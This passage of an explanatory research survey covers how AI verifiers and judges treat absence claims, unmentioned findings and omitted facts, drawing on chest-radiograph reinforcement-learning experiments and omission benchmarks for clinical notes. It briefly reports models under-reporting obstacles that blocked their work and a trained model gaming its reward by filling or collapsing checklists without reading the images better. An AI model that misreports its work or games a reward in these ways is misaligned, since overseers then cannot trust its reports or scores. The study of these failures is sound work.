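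The study trained small verifiers on scientific claims and varied only the evidence in the "not enough information" items. Verifiers trained with placeholder evidence scored an F1 of 1.000 for that label when the test also used placeholders. They never chose the label on either kind of harder item, so they scored 0.000 on both. The result was the same for three models, each trained five times.

People checked 54 of the harder test items and confirmed that the evidence was insufficient. These checks were needed because 10.8% of a larger pool of 250 candidate items turned out to be supported, refuted, ambiguous or otherwise invalid. Graders trained with placeholders recognised none of the 54 items as having insufficient evidence, and graders trained with unrelated passages recognised 21.6%. Most of the errors were false "supported" verdicts. Mixing all the methods in training raised the figure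 to 91.5%.

Training can remove an ability a model already has. Qwen2.5-7B, a general language model, recognised 96.3% of the 54 items without special training, partly because it chose "not enough information" too often. It recognised 1.1% after training with placeholders and 85.6% after training with a balanced mixture.

A verifier trained on placeholders learns to detect empty results and tends to accept a related passage as proof. This is a serious weakness for absence claims, because the evidence for them is often a relevant but incomplete list. The study recommends reporting results separately for each method of building items, along with the rate of false "supported" verdicts. Even good results on every method would leave the coverage rule untested, because none of the items contains a complete source in which the lack of a mention justifies "no".

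### Can a web search certify an absence claim?

Missing evidence best justifies the answer "no" when a search finds an official register or another exhaustive list. Razniewski and colleagues give examples of groups defined well enough to list in full, such as the members of the United Nations or the universities in a country that can award doctorates. Some web pages also state that a list is complete. A separate count can help confirm this. If 218 people have won the Nobel Prize in Physics and a correct list has 218 names, nobody is missing. In these cases the list justifies the "no", and the search only locates it. The verifier therefore needs the whole list, its date and its stated scope. Some graders retrieve only a few search snippets, which would not be enough.

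Many absence claims concern matters that no register covers. Nobody could compile a definitive list of Albert Einstein's hobbies, because it is unclear what counts as a hobby. Even when a register exists, it may cover only part of what the reader wants to know. Reading the full warnings section of the atropine label can show that a phrase is missing, but not that the drug is safe for people with kidney disease.

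Certifying that something doesn't exist is harder to defend when a search finds no list and no trace of it. *From Intent to Evidence* (2026), which proposes tests for AI research agents, includes requests to explain a made-up report, such as one by the bank Goldman Sachs on quantum encryption in agricultural irrigation. An agent passes if it searches broadly, finds no references to the report and concludes that it doesn't exist. That conclusion is plausible because a report from a famous bank would probably have left traces online. But the formal argument requires that no references exist, and failing to find any doesn't prove that. Whether or not the report exists, the agent is right to refuse to invent its contents, and it can do so without certifying that the report doesn't exist.

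How much an empty search proves depends on how likely it was to find the thing. Let $p$ be the probability, before searching, that a relevant trial exists, and $r$ the probability that the search would find it if it did. After an empty search, the probability that the trial exists is

$$\frac{p(1-r)}{1-pr}.$$

If $p$ is one half, a search that finds nothing lowers the probability to about 9% when it had a 90% chance of finding an existing trial, and only to 33% when it had a 50% chance. The probability reaches zero only if the search could not have missed the trial, which is the coverage rule's condition.

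It is difficult to know $r$ for the open web. Razniewski and colleagues explain that collections built from it are incomplete because the sources have gaps, some documents exist only in print or on pages that nothing links to, and extraction software misses facts. Testing a search on known trials gives an estimate of $r$, but that estimate will be too high if unknown trials are harder to find. Another method comes from ecology. If a biologist marks and releases seven fish, and 40% of a second catch have marks, the pond holds about 17 fish. Related estimates approached the true total for five of eight groups in Wikidata, a public knowledge base. But the method needs some finds to compare, so it doesn't apply directly to a search that found nothing.

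Even a very large collection of text can omit terms that exist. *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests how models respond to questions about things that don't exist, treats an invented term as nonexistent if it does not appear in a large collection of web text from 2023 or earlier. A later web search flagged 4.6% of these terms as existing. Removing them did not change the study's findings, so the method is good enough for comparing models, but its error rate is too high to certify any single claim. *PhantomBench* also notes that web search often helps chatbots decline to describe something that doesn't exist. As with the invented bank report, an empty search can be a good reason not to assert a claim, but it does not prove the claim false.

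A writer can often avoid the problem by claiming less. A writer would need complete knowledge of the world's research to support the claim "No trial has tested this drug in children." The writer could instead say "The registry listed no trial of this drug in children on 1 December," which requires only a complete search of one registry. A verifier can repeat that search if the registry keeps its past versions.

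A grader can also check whether the search behind a "no" was good enough. *GroundEval* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents, includes questions such as whether anyone wrote a review after a particular incident at a company. When the correct answer is "no", an agent that gives it passes only if it also looked in every place where the review should have been. This works well when the places are known in advance, as they are in a company's own files. For medical research, someone would first have to decide which registries, databases and languages a sufficient search must include.

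## How checkers read a finding that a record does not mention

Readers can use the coverage rule to interpret a missing finding only if they know what the record was supposed to cover. Medical records rarely state this, and doctors disagree about how to read them. Brady (2018), in *Radiology reporting*, describes a survey in which half of the doctors who order scans thought that a radiologist might not have looked at a feature the report didn't mention. Mehta, Assimacopoulos and colleagues (2019), in *Opinions, Views, and Expectations Concerning the Radiology Report*, asked doctors in South Dakota a similar question. 63% of 103 clinicians and three of the seven radiologists who replied agreed that leaving out an organ implies the radiologist did not look at it closely. But radiologists also leave out things they have checked and found normal. Jiang and colleagues therefore asked their annotators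 both which label applies to each condition and whether the report mentions the condition at all.

A verifier has to make the same choice about a finding that the record does not mention, and when its verdicts serve as a reward, the choice affects both the training and the measured result. Vosoughi, Kasturi and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph Report Checking*.

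### A checklist between the image and the sentence

The experiment uses two models. The first, which accepts images as well as text, fills in a checklist from a chest radiograph. Its prompt lists 12 findings, and for each one the model should report whether it is present, on which side, and what visible sign shows it. The model can also add a general remark. It often leaves some findings out, despite instructions to cover all 12.

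The second model, acting as the verifier, receives the checklist and one sentence from a radiology report, such as "No pleural effusion", and labels the sentence "supported" or "unsupported". Only the first model receives the image, and it does not receive the sentence, so the image can affect the verdict only through the checklist.

Only the first model was trained. A checklist earned a reward of 1 if the verdict matched the label the CheXpert labeller had extracted from the report, and 0 otherwise. The model wrote 16 checklists for each image, and the training compared the rewards within each set.

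In an early version, a checklist with a formatting error received no reward. The model learned to write valid checklists with all 12 findings, but the number it marked as present barely changed. Vosoughi and colleagues then had a program repair each checklist before the verifier read it, put the findings in a fixed order and enter every unmentioned finding as absent. This "training format" stopped the reward from depending on tidy formatting, but it also removed any penalty for omission itself. If the model left out pleural effusion, the verifier received an entry marking it absent, just as if the model had looked and found none.

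### Matched pairs and the Youden index

A verifier that accepts every sentence can look accurate when most of the sentences are true, so the study tested each sentence on two images. The source image belongs to the report that contains the sentence. The matched image comes from another examination whose labels agree with the source image's labels on 11 findings and differ on the one the sentence describes. A good verifier accepts "No pleural effusion" for the source image, where the label is "absent", and rejects it for the matched image, where the label is "present".

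The score for a set of pairs is the Youden index,

$$Y = \text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1.$$

Here sensitivity is the share of source images for which the verifier accepts the sentence, and specificity is the share of matched images for which it rejects the sentence. If a verifier accepts the sentence for 60 of 100 source images and rejects it for 55 of the 100 matched images, then $Y = 0.60 + 0.55 - 1 = 0.15$, or 15%. Any verifier that ignores the image scores zero, because it gives the same verdict on both images in a pair and is therefore right about exactly one of them. For example, a verifier that accepts every sentence scores $1 + 0 - 1 = 0$, and one that rejects every sentence scores $0 + 1 - 1 = 0$.

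The index does not show how many correct sentences the verifier rejects, and it can rise even when that number grows. If the verifier in the example became stricter, accepting the sentence for 45 source images and rejecting it for 75 matched ones, $Y$ would rise to 20%, but the verifier would reject 55 correct sentences instead of 40. The study therefore also reports the false-alarm rate, the share of source images for which the verifier rejects the sentence.

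### What training improved

Vosoughi and colleagues trained the checklist model three times, changing only the random seed, and ran three checkers on the saved checklists. The training checker is the model that supplied the rewards. The independent checker is MedGemma, a medical model from another family. The third is a simple rule that compares the checklist's "present" or "absent" mark with the sentence and counts an unmentioned finding as absent.

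The table shows results for 273 pairs from patients whose images were not used in training or development. The $Y$ scores are in per cent and the changes in percentage points, averaged over the three runs.

| Checker | $Y$ before training | Gain in $Y$ | Change in false alarms | Upper bound on that change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based check | 3.3 | +12.6 | −2.7 | +1.9 |
| Independent checker | 2.2 | +11.8 | +3.4 | +8.8 |
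| Training checker | 4.0 | +6.6 | +6.8 | +11.2 |

Before reading any of these checklists, the researchers required each of the two checkers not used in training to show a gain of at least five points that was clearly above zero, with an upper bound of no more than five points on its increase in false alarms. Both gains were large enough, but only the rule-based check met the false-alarm condition. On the 237 validation pairs, which the researchers had used during development, the gains were 8.3 and 7.0 points, and neither checker met the false-alarm condition. The data could not rule out a rise of more than five points in the independent checker's false alarms.

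The improvement depended on the images. When the researchers shuffled the checklists among images with the same type of sentence, the score from the rule-based check fell in all 200 shuffles for each run. But the model had learned only a few findings. On the validation images, it detected 67% of pleural effusions, up from 7%, but it also wrongly marked an effusion on 47% of the images labelled as having none, up from 1%. In two of the three runs, it marked an enlarged heart on every image.

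A simpler method also worked better. When the model behind the training checker read the sentence first, then looked at the image and reasoned step by step, it scored a $Y$ of 16.1% on the held-out pairs, with 18.6% false alarms. With the trained checklists, the same checker scored 10.6%, with 55.9% false alarms. The experiment is therefore more useful for understanding checkers than for checking reports.

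### The same checklists in two formats

The results above come from checklists as the model wrote them, without filling in the findings it omitted. During training, the training checker received only checklists with those gaps filled in. The model listed an average of 10.4 of the 12 findings before training, and 7.6, 10.7 and 11.9 after training in the three runs. In the first run, 30% of the checklists contained only one finding.

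One of these checklists lists only an enlarged central part of the chest and adds the remark "No other abnormalities are visible in this radiograph." The sentence to check was "No pleural effusions", which agreed with the label. Both language models rejected it because the checklist doesn't mention effusions, although the remark arguably rules them out. Both accepted the sentence once the program had entered effusion as absent.

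On the validation pairs, the training checker's false alarms rose by 21.1 points in the run whose checklist included the fewest findings, 10.5 points in the next, and 4.2 points in the run whose checklist included nearly all of them. The increases would follow this order if the checker rejected true denials of findings missing from the checklist, but three runs are too few to establish the relationship.

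The choice of format even determined which checker reported the larger gain:

| Pairs | Checker | Gain in $Y$, as written | Gain in $Y$, training format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | Training checker | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| Validation | Independent checker | 7.0 | 3.1 |
| Held-out | Training checker | 6.4 | 11.2 |
| Held-out | Independent checker | 12.5 | 9.6 |

On the validation pairs, the two checkers' shifts differed by 6.2 points (95% interval 2.0 to 10.5), although neither shift alone was clearly different from zero. The researchers had chosen this comparison in advance. They decided to repeat it on the held-out pairs only after seeing related results, and found a difference of 7.7 points (2.8 to 12.8). In a further analysis, also planned late, they attributed 4.6 of the 6.2 points to the added absences. The fixed order of the findings had no clear effect.

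The same three trained models could show a gain of 3 to 7 points on the validation pairs, depending on which single checker and format a developer reported.

### How eight checkers treated silence

Vosoughi and colleagues then gave the same checklists to six more language models. The table shows how often each of the eight models accepted a denial, such as "no pleural effusion", when the checklist did not mention the finding. The first figure in each cell is for the checklist as written, and the second is for the version that marks every unmentioned finding as absent. A denial is "true" if it agrees with the label and "false" if it disagrees.

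| Checker | True denials accepted (%) | False denials accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 1.0 → 80.0 | 1.3 → 74.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 40.0 → 99.0 | 44.3 → 96.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 45.0 → 97.0 | 49.4 → 89.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 56.0 → 99.0 | 54.4 → 96.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (training checker) | 64.0 → 99.0 | 65.8 → 97.5 |
| MedGemma-4B (independent checker) | 79.0 → 99.0 | 71.8 → 97.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 91.0 → 100.0 | 79.7 → 97.5 |
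| Phi-4-mini | 97.0 → 99.0 | 83.5 → 97.5 |

For the checklists as written, checkers accepted between 1.0% and 97.0% of true denials. Model size does not explain the spread, since the three general Gemma models, from smallest to largest, accepted 1%, 91% and 56%. These figures come from only 100 true and 79 false denials, but the range was almost as wide on the held-out pairs, from 1.6% to 91.3%.

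Most of the checkers accepted false denials nearly as often as true ones, because a checklist with no entry for effusion gives little information about whether the patient has one. A high acceptance rate therefore reflects a tendency to treat unmentioned findings as absent, and this tendency determines how much a model can raise its score by adding denials nobody checked.

Marking unmentioned findings as "absent" in the record raised the acceptance of true denials, but it also raised the acceptance of false ones to about 90% or more for every checker except Gemma-3-4B. The program added these entries without using the image, and the checkers treated them as correct. The change lowers the false-alarm rate, so a developer who tracked only that rate would see it as an improvement.

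MedGemma accepted false claims that an unmentioned finding was present more often when the checklist explicitly marked that finding as absent (39.8%, up from 24.1%). It may have been responding more to the finding's name, which now appeared in the checklist, than to the word "absent" beside it.

### Telling the checker what silence means

A possible remedy is to tell checkers how to read an unmentioned finding. In a later test, the researchers added one sentence to five checkers' prompts, stating that any of the 12 findings not on the checklist was absent. A checker that followed this closed-world instruction would treat the original and filled-in checklists alike.

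The training checker partly followed the instruction to read unmentioned findings as absent. On the validation pairs, writing out the absences reduced the rise in its false alarms by 5.3 points without the instruction but only 1.6 points with it, because the instructed checker was already treating more unmentioned findings as absent. The larger Qwen model responded to the instruction only on the held-out pairs, and MedGemma, OLMo-2 and Phi-4-mini showed no clear response on either set. MedGemma and the training checker still disagreed, by 7.4 points (3.1 to 12.1) on the validation pairs and by 5.0 points on the held-out pairs, where the interval just included zero.

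Saeed and Razniewski used three worked examples to illustrate the opposite rule, that the absence of a mention never refutes a claim. Examples might also make a closed-world instruction more effective, but Vosoughi and colleagues tested only a one-sentence instruction without examples.

One version of the prompt required the checker to quote the relevant checklist entry or reply that the finding was not listed. When the validation checklists omitted the finding, the training checker correctly reported this in 78.1% of its verdicts. MedGemma never did, and in 41.9% of these cases it gave the sentence it was checking as its evidence. A grader that requires quotations therefore needs a program to confirm that the quoted words are in the source.

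With this prompt, and with another that asked for reasoning before the verdict, the difference between the two checkers was no longer clearly above zero. But the intervals still included a difference of several points, so neither prompt is a proven fix.

The researchers also tried marking each gap as "not assessed", which is more accurate than "absent". For sentences that deny a finding, the training checker's false-alarm rate rose after training by 15.8 points with the gaps left blank, 20.0 with "not assessed" and 10.6 with "absent". But under the coverage rule, a checker should not confirm "no effusion" when nobody has assessed effusion. The study counts this as a false alarm because the label for effusion is "absent", so the rate penalises some verdicts that are reasonable given the checklist.

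### Charging for omissions

The original reward did not penalize omissions, so a follow-up experiment added a penalty of 0.25 times the share of the 12 findings that the checklist left out. Omitting three findings therefore lowered the reward by about 0.06. The researchers planned the follow-up before training the new models and again ran it three times.

Every validation checklist then listed all 12 findings. The training checker's false alarms rose by 5.5 points less than in the original runs, as expected if the gaps had caused many of them. The rule-based check's false alarms rose by 3.5 points, and no checker's gain in $Y$ clearly changed. The results again did not meet the criterion on false alarms.

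The model had filled the gaps without becoming better at reading the images. In one run, it marked a finding as present on 46.3% of the images for which a sentence correctly denied it, up from 28.2% in the corresponding original run. On the image from the earlier example, another new model marked all 12 findings absent, including the enlargement that its counterpart had reported. Vosoughi and colleagues suggest giving separate credit for correct statements of presence and of absence, which would reward the content of an entry rather than its existence.

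Without a penalty, a model can also go to the opposite extreme. When the researchers trained a different model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with the original reward, it went from listing 2.2 findings on average to listing exactly one, which it marked as present, and it showed no clear gain in $Y$. They trained this model only once, so the collapse may not be typical, but it shows that the training method doesn't transfer reliably.

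### Labels, runs and photographs

These scores all measure agreement with labels extracted from report text, and no radiologist checked the labels against the images. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, had two radiologists review 120 images from CheXpert, the collection behind the experiment. Each agreed with only about half of the labels. For 64 of the 70 images where at least one radiologist disagreed with the label, the written report supported the radiologist, which suggests extraction errors. The sample was split equally among six categories, including rare and difficult ones, so its error rate does not carry over directly to the matched pairs.

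Some of the findings this experiment treats as absent may also be ones the radiologist never mentioned. *VisualCheXbert* (2021) describes the common practice of counting blank report labels as negative, and this experiment may have followed it.

Wrong labels make the gains in $Y$ uncertain, but they cannot explain why the checkers disagree, because the checkers would disagree whatever the labels were. Using the same checklists, one checker accepted 1% of the denials and another accepted 97% of them.

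Having only three training runs limits the conclusions about training more than those about the checkers. The intervals reflect variation among patients for these three trained models, so a fourth run could fall outside them. The researchers chose the six additional checkers, the closed-world instruction and the re-reading of held-out checklists after seeing related results. All eight checkers are open models with at most about 30 billion parameters, so the spread among the leading models could be different.

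A planned test on everyday photographs did not reproduce the disagreement. It used 516 pairs of pictures that differed in whether one object, such as a boat, was present. Two untrained models listed the objects they detected, and two checkers judged statements about them. Recording unmentioned objects as absent changed the comparison between the two listing models by almost the same amount for both checkers (a difference of −0.7 points, −2.1 to 0.7). The listing models were right about the object that varied in roughly 95% of the images, which left little room for the checkers to differ.

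Marking the omitted objects as "not reported" lowered $Y$ by about eight points for both checkers. The Qwen checker rejected about a quarter of the true claims that an object was absent, which is defensible when the record gives no information. Gemma-3-12B accepted about a fifth of the false claims that an object was present, although the record listed that object as "not reported".

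## Why judges miss omitted facts and what restores detection

In the chest radiograph experiment, the checker received an incomplete record. A grader also has to handle the reverse case, in which the evidence is complete but the text omits something it should have stated. Developers usually give a language model the source and the text and ask whether anything important is missing. Models are much worse at this than at finding incorrect statements.

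### AbsenceBench

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested a very simple version of the task. It gave 14 language models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted, and asked them to list exactly the missing lines. The documents were poems, number sequences and pull requests (proposed changes to software code). A short program could solve every item by comparing the two versions line by line. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with step-by-step reasoning, reached an average F1 score of 71.2%, and no model scored above 40% on the pull requests.

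For comparison, Fu and colleagues gave three of the models documents with lines added instead of deleted. The table shows F1 scores in per cent.

| Model | Poems, added lines | Poems, deleted lines | Code, added lines | Code, deleted lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99.5 | 73.5 | 97.1 | 35.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99.5 | 30.2 | 92.1 | 31.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.5 | 32.8 | 86.2 | 29.0 |

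On average, the scores for deleted lines were 56.9 percentage points lower than those for added lines. Some of that gap may be because the added lines were easy to spot. They were about Harry Potter characters, so they stood out in a poem or a block of code, and the prompt told the models to expect them.

Fu and colleagues suggest that the rest comes from how transformers work. A transformer's attention mechanism compares a "query" for the current position with a "key" for each piece of the input, and gives the most weight to the pieces whose keys match best. A deleted line, unlike an added one, has no keys to match, so the model can only infer the gap from the lines around it.

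To test this idea, they put a marker reading "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. Average scores rose from 66.9% to 83.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 35.5% to 52.1% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 40.2% to 62.1% for Llama 4 Maverick. The gains fit the explanation but don't prove it, because marking every gap would make the task easier whatever the cause of the difficulty. Even with the markers, Claude scored only 64.9% on the pull requests. A grader can't use this remedy, because marking a gap requires already knowing where it is.

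All 14 models tested in *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* date from 2025 or earlier, and the leaderboard on the project's website still has Gemini 2.5 Flash in first place. Newer models have similar trouble with images. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tested nine models on 452 pictures edited to remove an essential part. In 50.6% of cases on average, the models correctly answered that the part was not visible. GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 46.9%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 54.2% and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of the nine, in 70.1%. When the part was left in, these three were right at least 97% of the time. The results may not carry over to text, but they show that newer models can still report a missing thing as present.

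### Clinical notes with one fact removed

Omissions are common in the texts that judges have to check. In three audits of AI scribes, which listen to a medical consultation and draft the clinical note, human reviewers found that omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors. AI agents also leave things out when they report on their own work. In two of the tests that OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) describes, the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did.

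*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) measures how well judges catch omissions in clinical notes. Fox works at Composo, which sells AI evaluation tools, and the paper recommends a method that he and his colleagues designed. They released the benchmark notes, prompts and judgements, so others can check the results.

The researchers first needed notes in which a known fact was certainly missing. They could not use clinicians' own notes as the standard, because all 98 they compared with the transcripts had at least one material discrepancy. The notes averaged 10.7 discrepancies each in one public collection and 7.1 in another. Over half of the discrepancies in the first collection were missing facts. In others, the note stated a tentative finding as certain, as when "i think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis.

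They therefore had a model list the facts in each transcript without seeing any note. The list covered pertinent negatives as well as positive findings, and kept any uncertainty in the doctor's words. Three model critics audited each list, and the researchers used it to repair the clinician's note. They tested the extraction on consultations they had written themselves, for which people had already listed the facts, and it recovered 646 of the 650 facts.

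The next step was to delete one fact from a copy of each repaired note. This was difficult because notes repeat themselves, with 32% of the facts appearing in more than one place. A panel of models checked whether each fact was really gone and whether the note still read naturally. Only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact passed. The benchmark therefore also includes partial removals. Of its 500 pairs of clean and flawed notes, the main tests used 495, from 112 consultations:

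- 150 in which no trace of the fact remains;
- 86 in which a fragment of the statement, or a closely related phrase beside it, remains;
- 57 in which a second full statement of the fact remains elsewhere in the note;
- 202 in which the error is an added or altered statement.

### Ranking a pair and flagging a single note

Fox and colleagues scored the judges in two ways. The more forgiving measure is paired discrimination, which asks whether the judge gives the flawed note a lower score than its clean twin. For $N$ pairs of flawed notes $f_i$ and clean notes $c_i$, and a judge that gives scores $s$, it is

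$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\mathbb{1}[s(f_i) < s(c_i)] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}[s(f_i) = s(c_i)]\right).$$

A judge that always gives both notes the same score gets a $D$ of 0.5, the same as a coin flip. One judge scored the flawed note lower in 43% of the omission pairs and tied the two notes in 41%, so its $D$ was about $0.43 + 0.205$, or 0.63.

In actual use, the judge receives one note, with no clean version to compare it to, and decides whether to flag it. A judge that reliably ranks clean notes above flawed versions of them may still be useless for this. Suppose it scores clean notes from different consultations anywhere from 7 to 10. If removing a fact lowers one note's score from 9 to 8.5, the judge has ranked that pair correctly, but 8.5 is still an ordinary score for a clean note. A test of single-note detection therefore compares the share of flawed notes the judge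 flags with the share of clean notes it flags by mistake. Fox and colleagues call detection usable if the detection rate exceeds the false-alarm rate by more than chance would explain and the false-alarm rate is at most 10%.

All eight judge designs tested use the same GPT-family model with reasoning switched off. The designs combine three choices: whether the judge checks only that the transcript supports the note ("support") or also that nothing important is missing, whether it answers yes or no or gives a score from 0 to 10, and whether it answers once or eight times. The last two columns are for single notes.

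| Judge checks | Answer | Times asked | $D$, added or altered | $D$, omissions | Notes with omissions flagged (%) | Clean notes flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6 | 8.9 |
| Support | Yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6 | 7.4 |
| Support | Score | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Support | Score | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3 | 31.8 |
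| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3 | 32.1 |
| Support and completeness | Score | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Support and completeness | Score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3 | 6.5 |

Paired discrimination was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered statements and 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. Nobody asked the judges in the top half of the table to look for omissions, so their low omission scores are unsurprising. The bottom half is better evidence of a real weakness, because those judges were explicitly told to check for missing information and still did only slightly better than chance on omissions. None of them met the standard for usable detection on single notes.

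Outside evidence supports only half of this comparison. On a separate collection of clinical texts with physician-labelled errors, the best of the eight designs had a paired discrimination of 0.827, but that collection contains no omissions. Nobody outside the project has confirmed that clinicians would regard the removed facts as failures of documentation, and a good note doesn't have to include every fact from the consultation.

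### Changes that only moved the threshold

The table also shows the effect of three obvious remedies. Asking about completeness made the judges flag more notes of both kinds. Asking for a score instead of a yes or no made them flag fewer of both. Asking eight times instead of once changed little.

Rewording the prompt helped slightly more. Composo's production judge had an instruction that "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting that line did not help. Detection was 13.1% with the line deleted and 25.6% with an instruction to report omissions in its place. False alarms stayed at 12.1%, above the 10% limit.

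Fox and colleagues also tried to improve the best of the eight designs with GEPA, a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score better. The highest-scoring prompt improved paired discrimination by only 0.004 on consultations that the search had not used.

DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* when they had three models judge whether answers to patients' medical questions left out anything important. They measured the AUC, the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen complete answer above a randomly chosen incomplete one. It ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, where 0.5 is chance, apart from one setting that they excluded as circular. On one dataset, adding worked examples and an instruction to search for gaps raised the share of incomplete answers that GPT-5 Mini caught from 39% to 57%, but its AUC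 fell from 0.64 to 0.58, so it was flagging more answers without getting better at telling which were incomplete. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers with any of the judges, clinicians would have had to read at least 90% of all the answers.

When a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, their reasons matched fully in only 24.6% of cases. For one answer about exercise in pregnancy, the clinician wanted a warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the judge flagged the lack of any mention of conditions such as preeclampsia (dangerously high blood pressure in pregnancy). A test that compares only the verdicts would count this as a success for the judge.

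### Listing the facts and checking each one

Detection improved when Fox and colleagues replaced the open question "is anything missing?" with a list of closed ones, such as "does the note record the clindamycin allergy?" Their pipeline works in four steps:

1. A model lists the facts in the transcript, about 39 per consultation, without seeing the note.
2. A second model removes facts that are unsupported or duplicated and grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral.
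3. The judge decides whether the note contains each fact fully, partly or not at all, and a further check looks again at the facts it called absent.
4. The pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

The list gives the judge a specific fact to look for, so the judge no longer has to detect the omission unprompted. It only has to report whether the note states that fact, not decide what the omission implies about the patient, a question on which checkers disagree widely.

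A single model call can also carry out the same procedure. An early GEPA search produced a prompt that told the judge to list the transcript's facts and then check each one. The prompt did poorly at first because the researchers ran it with reasoning switched off, which left the model no room to list and check the facts. With reasoning switched on, the model gave most clean notes exactly 10 out of 10, so the researchers could flag every note that scored lower.

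| | Pipeline | Single call |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission flagged | 24.6% (72 of 293) | 36.9% (108 of 293) |
| Clean notes flagged | 2.7% (3 of 112) | 6.2% (7 of 112) |
| Notes missing a critical fact flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| $D$, added or altered statements | 0.661 | 0.978 |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | about $0.05 |
| Content of a flag | The missing fact, its severity and a quotation | A score below 10 |

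The single call finds more omissions and costs less, but someone then has to reread the whole note to find out what is missing, whereas the pipeline's flags show which fact is missing. The single call also remains good at finding added and altered statements. The pipeline needs a separate judge for those because an invented finding doesn't remove any fact from the list. The researchers chose both flagging rules after seeing some of the results, though the pipeline did slightly better (27.8%) on the pairs they had not used to choose its rule.

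A further experiment separated the effect of the list from the effect of the individual verdicts. On 131 omission pairs that no prompt search had used, a judge that gave one score for the whole note had a paired discrimination of 0.570. Adding the list of facts to its prompt raised this to 0.634. A simpler version of the pipeline that gave a separate verdict for each fact reached 0.786, so the list accounts for about a third of the gain. A judge with both the list and reasoning reached only 0.699, so reasoning does not fully replace the separate verdicts.

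How a grader combines the verdicts also affects detection. One missing fact among about 38 barely changes the share of listed facts a note contains, which averaged 95.3% for clean notes and 92.9% for notes with an omission. In this smaller set, the pipeline caught 7.6% of the flawed notes when it applied a threshold to that share, and 20.6% when it applied the rule about critical facts to the same verdicts. The false-alarm rate was 2.1% with both methods.

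The researchers built the benchmark by listing facts from transcripts, much as the pipeline does, which could give the pipeline an unfair advantage. But its gain doesn't seem to depend on this similarity. A cruder recipe, which used different prompts and a different model to extract the facts, reached a paired discrimination of 0.801 on the same pairs. That recipe was useless for flagging single notes, though. It checked about 62 unfiltered facts per consultation, many of which no ordinary note would include, and flagged 98.7% of the clean notes.

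Fox, a physician, also reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best of the eight designs disagreed, without being told which had given which verdict. He sided with the pipeline on all ten. This is limited evidence, because he had designed the study and the sample was small.

Checklists did not help in every setting. DeLucia and colleagues had models write their own checklists for complete answers to patients' questions, and the AUC was 0.50 to 0.51, about chance, on the dataset where they tried this. Those models had only the question and the criteria for similar questions, whereas Fox and colleagues' model could take its facts from a transcript. A list of presence checks may therefore work only when a source determines which facts belong on it.

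### Facts that remain elsewhere in the note

Both methods fail when a fact deleted from one section of the note still appears in another. For example, an examination finding may be deleted from "Examination" but remain in the reasoning behind the diagnosis. The pipeline flagged none of the 57 notes of this kind, and the single call flagged four, about the same as its false-alarm rate.

These failures are partly a matter of definition, because the question was whether the note contains the fact, and it does. In 37 of the 61 such pairs in the whole benchmark, the remaining mention was in the assessment and plan section, where a careful reader could find it. But a doctor who looks only at the examination section would still miss it, and in 55 of the 61 pairs the remaining mention was under a different heading from the deleted one. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately so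 that the grader can report a fact as misplaced, but they have not tested this.

### Other judges, real notes and physicians

A Gemini-family judge did better than the GPT-family judge. With the same prompts and two of the eight designs, its paired discrimination was 0.951 and 0.961 for added or altered statements and 0.551 and 0.683 for omissions. The better design also caught between 19.1% and 20.5% of single notes with an omission, with false alarms between 0.9% and 3.6%. An open question about omissions can therefore give usable results with some judges. The improvement may come from reasoning, which the researchers couldn't switch off for this model. At a matched false-alarm rate of 2.1%, the pipeline had a modest advantage, catching 22.1% of the flawed notes while this judge caught 16.5%.

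The new methods' advantage also shrank on real notes. Fox and colleagues ran both methods on 261 notes from three commercial scribes, 87 with a verified omission and 174 in which a panel had found no errors. At the benchmark's thresholds, the pipeline flagged 22.4% of the notes without a known error, and the single call flagged 44.2%. Some of these flags may be correct, since real notes leave out many facts and the panel may have missed some. After the researchers reset its threshold, the single call caught 32.2% of the notes with an omission, with a false alarm rate of 5.2%. The best of the eight original designs caught 29.9%, with a false alarm rate of 9.8%. The researchers did not reset the pipeline's rule, so it has no demonstrated usable setting on real notes. Its flags were still informative, because 34 of the 45 it raised on notes with a verified omission named the fact the panel had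 found missing.

Physicians may not share the judges' particular weakness with omissions. Fox and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, who planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients and asked physicians to review them. The physicians caught a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of the factual errors. They reviewed short messages and had no transcript to check them against, so their detection rates aren't directly comparable with the judges' rates on clinical notes.

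## What common reward formulas pay for a negative claim or an omission

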